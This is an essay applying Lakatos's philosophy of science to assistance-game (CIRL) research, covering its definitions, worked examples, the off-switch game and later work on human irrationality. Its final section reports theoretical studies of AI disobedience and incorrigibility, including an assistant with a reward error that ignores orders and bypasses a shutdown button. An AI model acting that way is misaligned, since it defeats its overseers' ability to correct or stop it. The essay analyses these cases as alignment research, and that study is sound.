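# Progress or repair in assistance-game research, 2016 to 2025: an appraisal by Lakatos's criteria

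## The 2016 assistance game and what it predicted

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system work for the same payoff, but only the person knows at the start what that payoff depends on. The AI system has to learn this from the person, by watching what she does and perhaps by asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which is still often called CIRL. Researchers have since extended it to people who make mistakes, to several people at once, to situations in which neither side sees everything, and to environments far larger than the toy problems of 2016.

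The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that research progresses when its extensions predict something new that is later found, and that it is merely being repaired when they only remove limitations everybody already knew about. Assistance games suit his test because their starting point is definite: one definition, a few theorems, a worked example and a small set of simulations.

### Rewards, beliefs and inference

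A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Much AI research consists of giving a system a reward function and letting an algorithm search for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The weak point is the reward function, because people are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

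The search usually takes place in a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, an agent sees the state of the world and picks an action. It collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the solution is a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

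In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the full state but receives observations that carry some information about it. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and is updated after every action and observation. An old theorem shows that this belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to choosing its best next action. Algorithms can solve MDPs in polynomial time, but POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and nobody has a fast general method for problems in that class. Hadfield-Menell (2021) covers this background at length in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

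Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. This is the reverse of planning, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using the inverse method to find out what people want. One is easy to fix. A robot that watches its owner's mornings will learn that coffee is rewarding and may then seek coffee for itself, when she wants it to make coffee for her.

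The other flaw, which led to the game, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if she were alone, doing the task as well as she can for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert". But efficiently making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee. The assumption doesn't account for a good teacher showing where the spare supplies are and explaining what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, or a good pupil asking what the button with the steam symbol does.

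### The definition

A CIRL game is a Markov decision process with a second player and a secret. It consists of:

- S, the set of world states;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant (the 2016 paper calls the assistant "the robot");
- T, the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this human wants;
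- R, a reward function that turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number;
- P₀, a prior probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- γ, the discount factor.

The first state and θ are drawn from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the assistant see the current state, act, observe each other's action, and both receive the reward that R gives for the true θ. The assistant's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it has to infer θ from the human's actions.

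The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, although the definition requires neither. The assistant gets more reward when it knows θ better, and the human receives the same reward. In 2014, Fern and colleagues had already published a model of a helper that must discover a person's hidden goal. They treated the person as part of the environment, whereas CIRL treats her as a player who can change her behaviour because the assistant is watching.

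Economists have long studied the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another. For example, an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish their game from this problem because an artificial agent has no desires of its own. On their account, misalignment comes entirely from the gap in information, because if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in.

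The definition also makes some strong simplifications. There is one human, she knows θ perfectly from the start, θ never changes, and both players see the whole state of the world. Hadfield-Menell later told AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, that CIRL is the simplest base case of an assistance game and that the real one has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo". The 2016 paper already proposes at least one of the later extensions, a version with a group of humans whose objectives compete.

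### Why one agent's problem is enough

Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, even when the players want the same thing. In the general case, the decentralised POMDP, each player has to form beliefs about the other's observations and beliefs, and known algorithms need time that grows doubly exponentially. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because the human's only private information is θ, which she learns once, and the assistant has none.

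The proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible value of θ. The human then takes the action specified for her own θ. Every pair of policies for the two players corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator, and vice versa, so the best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair. The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP in which each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, giving |S|·|Θ| hidden states. With 100 world states and 10 candidate values of θ, there are 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts.

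It follows that the assistant does not need to remember the history of the game. A single agent in a POMDP can act optimally using only its current belief about the state. The coordinator sees the world state, so it is uncertain only about θ, and the assistant has seen the same events and holds the same belief. There is therefore always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's action depends only on the current world state and its current belief about θ, while the human's action depends on those two things and θ itself.

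However, part of the difficulty moves into the coordinator's choices, because a rule for the human must specify an action for every possible θ. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, the coordinator chooses among 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 options at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later tried to reduce this exponential growth in options in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

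### Paperclips and staples

A simple two-move game shows that a human can do better by choosing an action that teaches her assistant than by choosing the action worth most on its own. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant sees what she made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, and the assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

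The assistant will learn nothing more after her move, so it does best to act as if θ equalled the average of the values it still considers possible. For example, if it knew that she makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, it would respond to two staples by acting as if θ were one sixth.

Suppose first that she ignores the assistant and maximises the value of her own two items. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this will make 90 staples if she makes two staples, 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

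Now suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples to paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But her choice also determines what the assistant makes next. If she makes two staples, it makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more and far outweighs the 0.02 she gave up.

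How far from the middle does this remain worth doing? Her choice is really between totals: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. She is indifferent when

1 + 50 = 92(1 − θ), that is, θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

On the other side, the alternative is 92 paperclips, and 1 + 50 = 92θ gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two thresholds she should make one of each, whereas an expert who ignored the assistant would do so only at a single value of θ. The assistant has no reason to change its answers once she adopts the new rule. If she makes two staples, θ is below 41/92 and 90 staples are still the best reply, while if she makes one of each, θ averages 0.5 and the best reply is still 50 of each. Each player's policy is then the best response to the other's, so the pair is stable.

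Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that there exist games in which the human's best response to an assistant that runs inverse reinforcement learning is something other than expert demonstration. The theorem doesn't establish how common such games are or how much is at stake in them. Very little is at stake in the example, where the thresholds enclose 10/92 of the possible values of θ and her teaching raises the total, averaged over all values, from 69 to about 69.3.

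### Teaching in a simulated gridworld

Teaching matters far more in another experiment in the same paper. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid. Certain points on the grid radiate a feature that fades with distance, and θ assigns each feature a weight between −1 and 1, so some places are worth being near and others worth avoiding. During the first half of the game, the human steers while the assistant watches. In the second half, the assistant starts from a random square and acts alone, using what it has inferred about θ. It makes this inference by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that models the demonstrator as roughly but not perfectly optimal.

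The experiment compared two kinds of demonstrator, an expert and a teacher. The expert goes straight to the best spot on the grid and stays there, which shows the assistant where the peak is and little else. The teacher uses an approximate method that estimates how much of each feature a robot that knew θ would collect on average, then chooses a route that balances reward along the way against similarity to that profile. In the paper's illustrated example, the teacher's route visits both high-reward areas.

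Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random values of θ and ran both kinds of demonstration on each, once with 3 features and once with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward that the assistant loses by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one. According to the thesis, regret fell from 11.3 under expert demonstration to 0.2 under teaching with 3 features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. Teaching also brought the inferred rewards closer to the true ones, and the resulting behaviour closer to what the true rewards would produce. With 10 features, however, the distance between inferred and true rewards only shrank from 15.3 to 13.3, although regret fell by almost three quarters. The assistant acted much better after learning only slightly more about what the human wanted in general, presumably because the teacher's route conveyed the parts of θ that mattered for acting on that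 grid.

A follow-up varied how competent the assistant assumed its human to be. Regret was lowest in the middle of the range. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfect behaviour also has trouble, because many values of θ share the same perfect route and the human has no way to show it which value is correct.

Software simulated the human in these experiments, following a teaching procedure designed for the assistant's method of inference. The result is good evidence that teaching helps by a wide margin in this setting if somebody does it, but in 2016 it was still an open question whether people do.

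### What to expect if the model is right

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered that question by predicting that experienced users of systems that learn from demonstration would give "demonstrations optimized for fast learning rather than demonstrations that maximize reward". This is the claim in the 2016 work most open to refutation, because it concerns how real people behave and anyone with volunteers and a learning robot can test it, as later researchers did. It also matters in practice, because most systems of the time assumed expert demonstrations and would misread users who teach instead.

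The game predicts that people will teach, but it does not settle how. Researchers on optimal teaching had studied for decades how to choose examples for a learner, and CIRL adds a way to derive the wish to teach from the shared reward instead of assuming it. The optimal pair of policies is the best that two players could do if they agreed on everything before the human saw θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". The thesis also proves that two players can each respond optimally to the other and still do worse than another pair of policies would.

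On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described an extreme case, a training maze in which the human's moves carry no penalty. She could use left and right as binary digits to encode her entire reward function, and an assistant with the same codebook would learn it very precisely. An assistant with a slightly different codebook might do the reverse of what she wants. The forecast therefore has a weak form, that people will depart from expert performance to inform the machine, and a strong form, that they will depart from it in the way the optimal policies prescribe. Evidence for the weak form is much easier to find.

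The model also implies that assistants will learn actively. An assistant that shares the human's reward but does not know θ should be willing to make an effort to learn it, by asking about the steam button or trying to make coffee while the human watches. The 2016 paper argues for this from the assistant's incentives and gives an everyday illustration, but neither the office-supplies example nor the gridworld demonstrates it. In both, the assistant takes no actions until the learning phase is over.

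Unlike the expectation about teaching, this one concerns machines that solve the game, and in 2016 nobody had built such a machine outside a toy problem. It may only describe what the optimal policy contains, rather than predict anything about the world. Hadfield-Menell later gave this doubt some support when he told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building a current system as the solution to one would not by itself do much about the largest risks from AI.

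The same doubt applies to the best-known of the three expectations, that an assistant unsure of what people want will let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled an assistant that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human either allow it or press the switch. They proved that if the human is rational, an assistant that thinks its plan might help or might harm her does strictly best by announcing it, because she will block exactly the harmful plans. They also proved that an assistant certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if she might choose wrongly.

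## How to apply Lakatos's test to this programme

The 2016 work gave rise to three expectations: people will teach their assistants, assistants will make an effort to learn, and an assistant unsure of its plan will let a person stop it. Researchers then spent years relaxing the assumptions behind these results. Relaxing an assumption can be progress or repair, and applying Lakatos's standard for telling them apart takes a good deal of judgement. The appraiser has to decide what counts as new, what counts as a fact when the theory is mathematical, and which papers belong together. Some of these choices change the verdict. Nobody appears to have published such an appraisal of assistance games, so there is no established practice to follow.

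### Core, belt and heuristic

Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics alongside Karl Popper. For Popper, a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it, and scientists should drop it once they make such an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that they often keep it anyway. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics could not account for a shift in Mercury's orbit, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep it until Einstein offered a better theory.

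Lakatos appraised whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a hard core, a few commitments that its researchers agree not to give up. The core often predicts nothing on its own. For example, nobody can use Newton's laws to predict what they will see in the night sky without adding the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. These additions form the protective belt. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that something in the core or the belt is wrong. Researchers in the programme blame the belt and change it.

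In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagined a planet that strays slightly from the path that Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian keeps the laws and suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first one. He calculates the unseen planet's orbit, and astronomers build a bigger telescope to look for it. If they see nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and he sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite detects nothing, he may question the theory behind its instruments. Each suggestion gives astronomers something to look for that they had no reason to expect before, even though his suggestions look like excuses. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 after two mathematicians had reasoned this way about the orbit of Uranus.

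A programme also has a plan for what to work on next, called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law rules this out, because the planet must pull on the sun too, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning, and let the planets pull on one another. He looked anxiously at the observations only at that stage. Lakatos concluded that Newton must have known that his first models were false and roughly what would replace them. A limitation that is obvious from the start, such as the single human in the 2016 game, therefore does not count against a programme, which should be judged by what researchers find when they remove the limitation.

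The move from one theory to the next is a problem shift. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a shift theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts some fact that was unexpected under the old one, and empirically progressive if some of these new predictions are then confirmed. A shift that is not both is degenerating. We can tell by logic alone whether a theory predicts something new, but confirmation, he warned, "may take an indefinite time". He had already allowed for this delay in 1968, when he required a programme to add content at every step but to produce confirmations only intermittently.

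A prediction does not count as new if it only extends an earlier observation to more cases of the same kind. Someone who sees one white swan and concludes that all swans are white predicts only more white swans. Similarly, a researcher who repeats the 2016 gridworld experiment on a larger grid and again finds that teaching helps has confirmed an old result.

Lakatos called a change "ad hoc" for any of three reasons, which the straying planet can illustrate. An astronomer could exempt this planet from Newton's laws, but that would predict nothing new. He could propose an unseen planet that no telescope ever finds, leaving his new prediction unconfirmed. Or he could add a small correction to the law of gravitation only because it fits the data. Even if the correction gave the right answer for other orbits, it would be ad hoc because it had no basis in the programme's own plan.

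The complaint about patches is the hardest to apply, because a critic has to know what the plan was. *Moving Too Fast*, an article on how hypotheses become ad hoc, proposes a definition that does not depend on the plan. Under this definition, a hypothesis is ad hoc if contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though the core, the auxiliary assumptions and the evidence together do not entail it. This may be too strict here, because a bold guess that later succeeds could still count as ad hoc. Lakatos's version allows guesses that are in the spirit of the programme.

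### What counts as new

Lakatos first took "new" to mean new in time. Carrier (1988), in *On Novel Facts*, points out that this was a strong requirement, because a fact had to be both previously unknown and improbable in the light of accepted knowledge. The return of Halley's comet qualifies, since Halley observed part of the comet's path, used Newton's mechanics to work out the rest, and predicted when and where it would reappear. But the shift in Mercury's orbit doesn't, because astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. Scientists generally regard that explanation as a success for Einstein, so the definition must be too narrow. Lakatos soon loosened it to admit old facts that a programme explains in a new way.

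Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 to look instead at how the theory came about. On his account, a known fact can still count as new if nobody devised the theory to explain it. Einstein had been working on other problems, and the right figure for Mercury's orbit was a by-product of his calculations. John Worrall developed the idea, focusing more on what goes into a theory than on what its author had in mind. If a researcher uses a measurement to set an adjustable number in her theory, the theory's agreement with that measurement doesn't count as support for it.

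Alan Musgrave preferred to compare a theory with its best competitor. By his test, a fact counts as new if the competitor does not predict it, or predicts the opposite. The appraiser doesn't have to reconstruct what a scientist was thinking, but does need to know which theories are competitors and what they imply. The test is also easier to pass when the competitors are weak.

The three accounts agree about Halley's comet and come apart elsewhere:

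| Fact and the theory that implies it | New in time? | Unused in building the theory? | Unexpected on rival theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halley's comet returns on schedule (Newton) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's orbit shifts (Einstein) | No | Yes | Yes |
| People depart from expert performance in order to teach (assistance game) | No | No | Partly |

The last row needs explaining because teaching is the 2016 paper's best-known forecast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to allow the kind of teaching in their coffee example, so implying that people teach counts for little in the game's favour. Teaching was also not wholly unexpected outside the programme, since research on optimal teaching already studied informative examples. The finer parts of the forecast count for more, because the coffee example doesn't indicate how much reward an experienced user will give up to inform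 a machine, or in which situations she will do so.

For assistance games, novelty of use is the best of the three standards. The suspicion about this field is that researchers notice a limitation, change the model to remove it, and then report its removal as a discovery. Under novelty of use, the removal doesn't count as progress, because the limitation guided the change. Anything else that follows from the new model does count, even if psychologists or economists already knew it. Novelty in time would exclude those known results, which seems too strict because assistance games are a recent addition to the study of teaching and helping.

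The test has a practical weakness because published papers tidy up the order in which things happened. A researcher can adjust a simulation until an effect appears and then present the effect as a finding. One precaution is to treat whatever the designers wrote into a simulated human as already used in building the theory. By that rule, it is hardly surprising that the simulated teacher of 2016 taught well, although the size of the gain could have been.

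Musgrave's comparison is still useful as a second check, since a fact that every competing approach predicts is no reason to prefer assistance games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's last paper, written with Zahar, uses both tests. It counts a fact as new if no rival predicts it and, where the fact was already known, nobody devised the core to explain it.

### What counts as a fact about a game

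Most results about assistance games are mathematical. A theorem about a game follows from the game's definition, so observations cannot prove it false as they can a forecast about a comet. In this report, "model result" means a theorem or simulation about the game, and "world result" means an observation of real people or deployed systems.

The reduction of the 2016 game to a single agent's problem was more than a routine exercise, because nobody could have inferred from earlier work on such games that this one would be so much easier. A strict critic would count only results about the world, because Lakatos defined progress in terms of empirical content and researchers can prove theorems about any game they care to define. But that rule would not distinguish the reduction from a routine exercise.

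Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* gives reasons to be more generous. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and students try to prove that, for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student then offers a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response is to restrict the formula to solids without holes or tunnels. That rescues the formula by narrowing it, but it also excludes solids that satisfy the formula. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, two of them ring-shaped, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. A better response is to find the hidden step in the proof that fails for the counterexample, and then to look for a relation that covers every solid. Mathematicians learn something from this that was not in the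 original formula.

The same choice comes up when a theorem about assistance games fails for people who make mistakes. A researcher can restrict the theorem to people who never make mistakes, which keeps it true but adds no knowledge. Or she can work out how the conclusion depends on the mistakes, and perhaps find an error rate at which it reverses. The second result is new in a sense Lakatos would have recognised, even though she has not observed anyone.

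A mathematical research programme can also degenerate, and Lakatos accused Rudolf Carnap's of doing so. Carnap set out to show how far evidence supports scientific theories, but ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. His programme made no empirical predictions that could fail. Lakatos objected that it had drifted towards less interesting problems, many of which arose only from earlier attempts at a solution.

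Some work on assistance games is open to the same objection. For example, the coordinator's enormous list of options exists only because of the way the 2016 proof rewrites the game. A faster way to handle that list, such as Malik and colleagues sought, counts for more if it lets researchers study a question about people and machines that they couldn't study before.

A working assistant is good evidence for the programme when real people use it and the game implied something about the outcome that could have proved false. Engineers may prefer the simpler test of whether anybody has built an assistant that works, but a system can succeed for reasons unrelated to the game, such as a larger neural network or more data. If software plays the part of the human, success shows only that the assistant suits that software. And if assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, as Hadfield-Menell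 told AXRP, a shortage of products should not count heavily against them.

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Like assistance-game research, much of economic theory derives behaviour by assuming that agents have goals and choose well, and it tends to prove results before testing them. After Lakatos's death, his students and colleagues met at Nafplion in Greece to apply his ideas to episodes from the history of science, and Spiro Latsis edited a volume of the papers on economics.

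Latsis argued that the standard theory of the firm was a degenerating programme. Mark Blaug, a historian of economics who also wrote for the volume, complained for years afterwards that his colleagues prized formal elegance and neglected predictions that could fail. Lakatos had been gentler in a 1968 footnote, where he blamed economists' reluctance to accept Popper's method on the damage that crude demands for refutation do to a young programme.

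The economists' experience suggests judging empirical and mathematical progress separately. Blaug's complaint is a good reason to call a shift empirically progressive only when an observation of the world confirms something new. A surprising theorem, or a simulation whose outcome nobody built in, counts as mathematical progress. Such results deserve credit, but even many of them would not make up for a lack of observations of people.

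### Where the programme begins and ends

A critic who chooses the core after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, treats this as an unsolved difficulty. Even Lakatos admitted that people can identify a programme's core only with hindsight, and Allan asks for clear rules against arbitrary selection but has none to suggest. Assistance games offer a partial way out because they have a founding definition. The core can consist of the parts of that definition on which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves relied to set the game apart from earlier models. There are three:

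- the assistant's payoff is the human's payoff;
- the payoff depends on a reward parameter, θ, that the assistant does not know at the start;
- the human is a player, who can change what she does because the assistant is there.

The other assumptions belong to the belt. They include a single human, a fixed θ, a full view of the world for both players, a prior that both know, and whatever human model the assistant uses to interpret behaviour. The human's perfect knowledge of θ is harder to place, because the 2016 definition includes it and the proofs depend on it. But if CIRL is only the base case, as Hadfield-Menell holds, a game can lose some of these simplifications and remain an assistance game, so her perfect knowledge can go into the belt too.

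Researchers may never have decided to protect these three commitments. Musgrave doubted that scientists make such decisions at all, and pointed out that Newtonians had discussed changing the law of gravitation itself. Allan suggests that people keep a core because they would lose an explanation by changing it. This fits assistance games well, because without the shared payoff the assistant has no built-in reason to learn what the human wants, and if the human is modelled as part of the environment, she has no reason to teach the assistant.

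The core could also be defined much more broadly. Stuart Russell, one of the 2016 authors, proposed three principles for AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell makes the similarly broad claim that designers can approach alignment by building systems that respond to uncertainty about the goal their principal intended.

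The wide core doesn't require a game, so it would include inverse reward design, a method from the thesis in which a system treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she really wanted. It would arguably also include much of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method by which companies train language models on people's judgements of their output. Every success of RLHF would then count in favour of assistance games, and the dispute over whether assistance is better than reward learning would take place within one programme. The narrow core keeps assistance and reward learning separate, but it also excludes some useful work by the same researchers, which then can't count in the programme's favour.

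The narrow core also excludes the 2014 model of a helper by Fern and colleagues, which is a precursor of the programme although it was already close to the 2016 game. Their model is a POMDP in which the person's goal is a hidden part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it counts as a special case of CIRL, with θ standing for the goal. The model has the payoff and the hidden parameter, but it is not the programme's first member because the human is part of the environment.

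A theory that absorbs an earlier one as a special case must also imply something new to count as progress. Lakatos's example of failure was the followers of Descartes, who translated Newton's gravitation into their own language of pushes and vortices. He called the result a "mere linguistic exercise" because it led to nothing new. Assistance games meet the condition for progress because they imply that the human has an incentive to teach, which the hidden-goal model does not imply.

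The other two expectations of 2016 look less original by this measure. Any agent that solves a POMDP well will gather information when doing so raises its expected reward, so a 2014-style helper already had a reason to ask questions. The off-switch result may not need a human player either. Its proof works with a person who reliably blocks harmful plans, and a model could treat that behaviour as a fixed feature of the environment. If so, only teaching depends on the full 2016 core.

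The positive heuristic is less detailed than the core. One of the two extensions proposed in the 2016 paper is a game in which the assistant serves several humans with competing objectives and tries to maximise their collective utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as "akin to mechanism design", the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have conflicting interests and private information. This extension is hard to reconcile with the core, because people who want different things cannot all share one payoff with the assistant. It stays within the programme only if the group as a whole takes the place of the single human.

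The 2016 paper also named the coordination problem as future work. This is the problem of how two independent players actually come to adopt policies that fit together. The mismatched codebooks in Hadfield-Menell's maze are a case where the policies do not fit.

Each of Newton's successive models showed what the next should correct. The 2016 paper names two goals but doesn't say how to reach either. Its main text mentions neither a human who is unsure of her own θ nor a world that the players can see only in part. Hadfield-Menell's longer list on AXRP includes partial information, but it came later, so it can't count as announcing work that was already published. An unannounced extension isn't necessarily a patch, since it may be an obvious next step from the definition, but that needs to be argued.

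### Five questions for each shift

With these choices made, five questions are enough to score any later change to the game:

1. What trouble prompted it?
2. Did the 2016 paper announce it?
3. What new consequence follows, apart from the removal of the trouble?
4. Has anybody tested that consequence, and did the test involve real people or only the model?
5. Did a rival approach lead people to expect the same thing?

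Responding to a known problem does not count against a shift, since Lakatos's Newtonian also began with a planet that was not where the theory predicted. The third question matters most. If the shift's only consequence is that it removes the problem, it is ad hoc in the plainest sense and counts as repair. If it has a new consequence that nobody has tested on people, it is theoretically progressive, but whether it is empirically progressive remains open. A failed test counts against a shift more than the lack of a test does. The answer about rivals affects who gets the credit, and the answer about the 2016 paper helps to distinguish a planned step from a patch.

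The programme's first step, from inverse reinforcement learning to the 2016 game, is a convenient case for trying the test. The step addressed a problem with the older method, which left no room for teaching. No earlier work in the programme could have announced the step, because the programme starts here. The step makes a new prediction that experienced users will sacrifice reward to inform a machine, and that how much they sacrifice depends on what the machine will do with the information. Research on optimal teaching had anticipated part of this prediction, and in 2016 only simulations and a worked example bore on it. The step therefore counts as theoretically progressive, mostly because of the more detailed parts of its prediction, but whether it was empirically progressive was still an open question in 2016.

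These answers will sometimes be matters of degree. It can be hard to tell whether a consequence is really new or follows so directly from the change that any competent reader would have foreseen it. Lakatos himself placed programmes on a continuous scale, with pseudoscience at zero, and thought a programme could move up or down it over time.

### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that the test sets no time limit. If scientists must abandon a programme as soon as it degenerates, they will abandon some that would have recovered. But the test rules nothing out if they may continue indefinitely, and Feyerabend saw little difference between that and his own slogan, "anything goes".

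One of Lakatos's favourite examples strengthens the objection. In 1815, William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at 35.5, did not fit, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the claim had no foundation. After 1910, physicists found that an apparently pure element can be a mixture of atoms that have different weights but behave identically in chemical reactions. A critic in 1860 could therefore have judged the record of Prout's programme quite accurately and still been wrong about its prospects.

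In 1974, Lakatos's student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditarian ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method.

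Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. A philosopher can judge how a programme stands today without telling scientists to leave it or funders to stop funding it. He asked only that people who stay with a degenerating programme admit that it has made no new predictions, or that its predictions have failed. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest anybody. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed answer, and the problem is still open.

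Lakatos's position looks incomplete as a general theory of how scientists should behave, because it sets no time limit. This matters less for a judgement on the years 2016 to 2025, which can be accurate for its date and still leave researchers free to continue. Nine years is short compared with Prout's century, and Lakatos wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently. He also held that no theory is eliminated until a better one exists, so a poor result for assistance games would mean little unless the alternatives were assessed too. The result could also be reversed, because on his account a defeated programme can recover if a new version predicts more than the last one and some of the new predictions are confirmed.

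## Dropping the assumption that people are rational and know what they want

The off-switch result of 2016 depends on the person knowing θ exactly and acting on it without error. Real people misjudge plans and learn what they like as they go. Within a year, researchers had begun to change the model of the human to allow for this.

### When deference fails

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives orders to an assistant that is free to disobey. In each round she orders one of several actions. She is noisily rational, meaning that she orders better actions more often than worse ones. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and θ is the list of weights. The assistant estimates θ from her orders so far and carries out whichever action it calculates to be best.

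"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proved that the best possible assistant obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, the assistant gradually learns what she wants and eventually follows an order only when it is the best one available. The less rational she is, the more the assistant can eventually gain for her by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence. The off-switch paper had already tied deference to the assistant's uncertainty and the person's rationality, but it took the uncertainty as given and so did not show that deference declines as the assistant learns from orders.

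Disobedience is welcome only if the assistant has the right model of what the person might want. The assistant will never follow an order unless some set of preferences it can represent makes that order the best choice. In simulations, an assistant whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model instead included irrelevant extra features, the assistant obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

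*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a harsher case. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers that action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the person orders. In half of these games θ is 1, so 5% of all games end in a loss of 50, which lowers the person's average outcome by 2.5. The other games are worth at most 2 each, which is too little to offset these losses, so her average outcome is negative.

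A shutdown button doesn't help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey, because it wrongly calculates that shutting down is a mistake. If it is forced to obey, the human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one, and earn 0.9 on average. But if the assistant can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, it will take that route. Carey also tried rewarding the assistant for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound assistant shut itself down, while a reward that exactly makes up for what it loses works only if avoiding the button carries some small penalty.

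None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which requires the assistant to have correct beliefs about θ. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button for when something else has gone wrong. He wrote that a theorem is "no substitute for a working shutdown button" if it holds only when the prior and the reward function contain no errors.

Milli and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection and suggested three remedies. Designers can give the assistant more features than it seems to need, so that it errs towards obedience. They can have it use the value of θ that makes the person's orders most probable, because such an assistant, unlike the theoretically best one, acts the same even if it misjudges how noisy she is. They can also have it check its model for missing features. An assistant that uses this value of θ should nearly always agree with a person's first order,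 so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing. In simulations with missing features, an assistant that obeyed ten orders while making this check, and kept obeying if the check failed, earned more than one that made no check. Carey answered that a system protected against some errors is still exposed to the rest.

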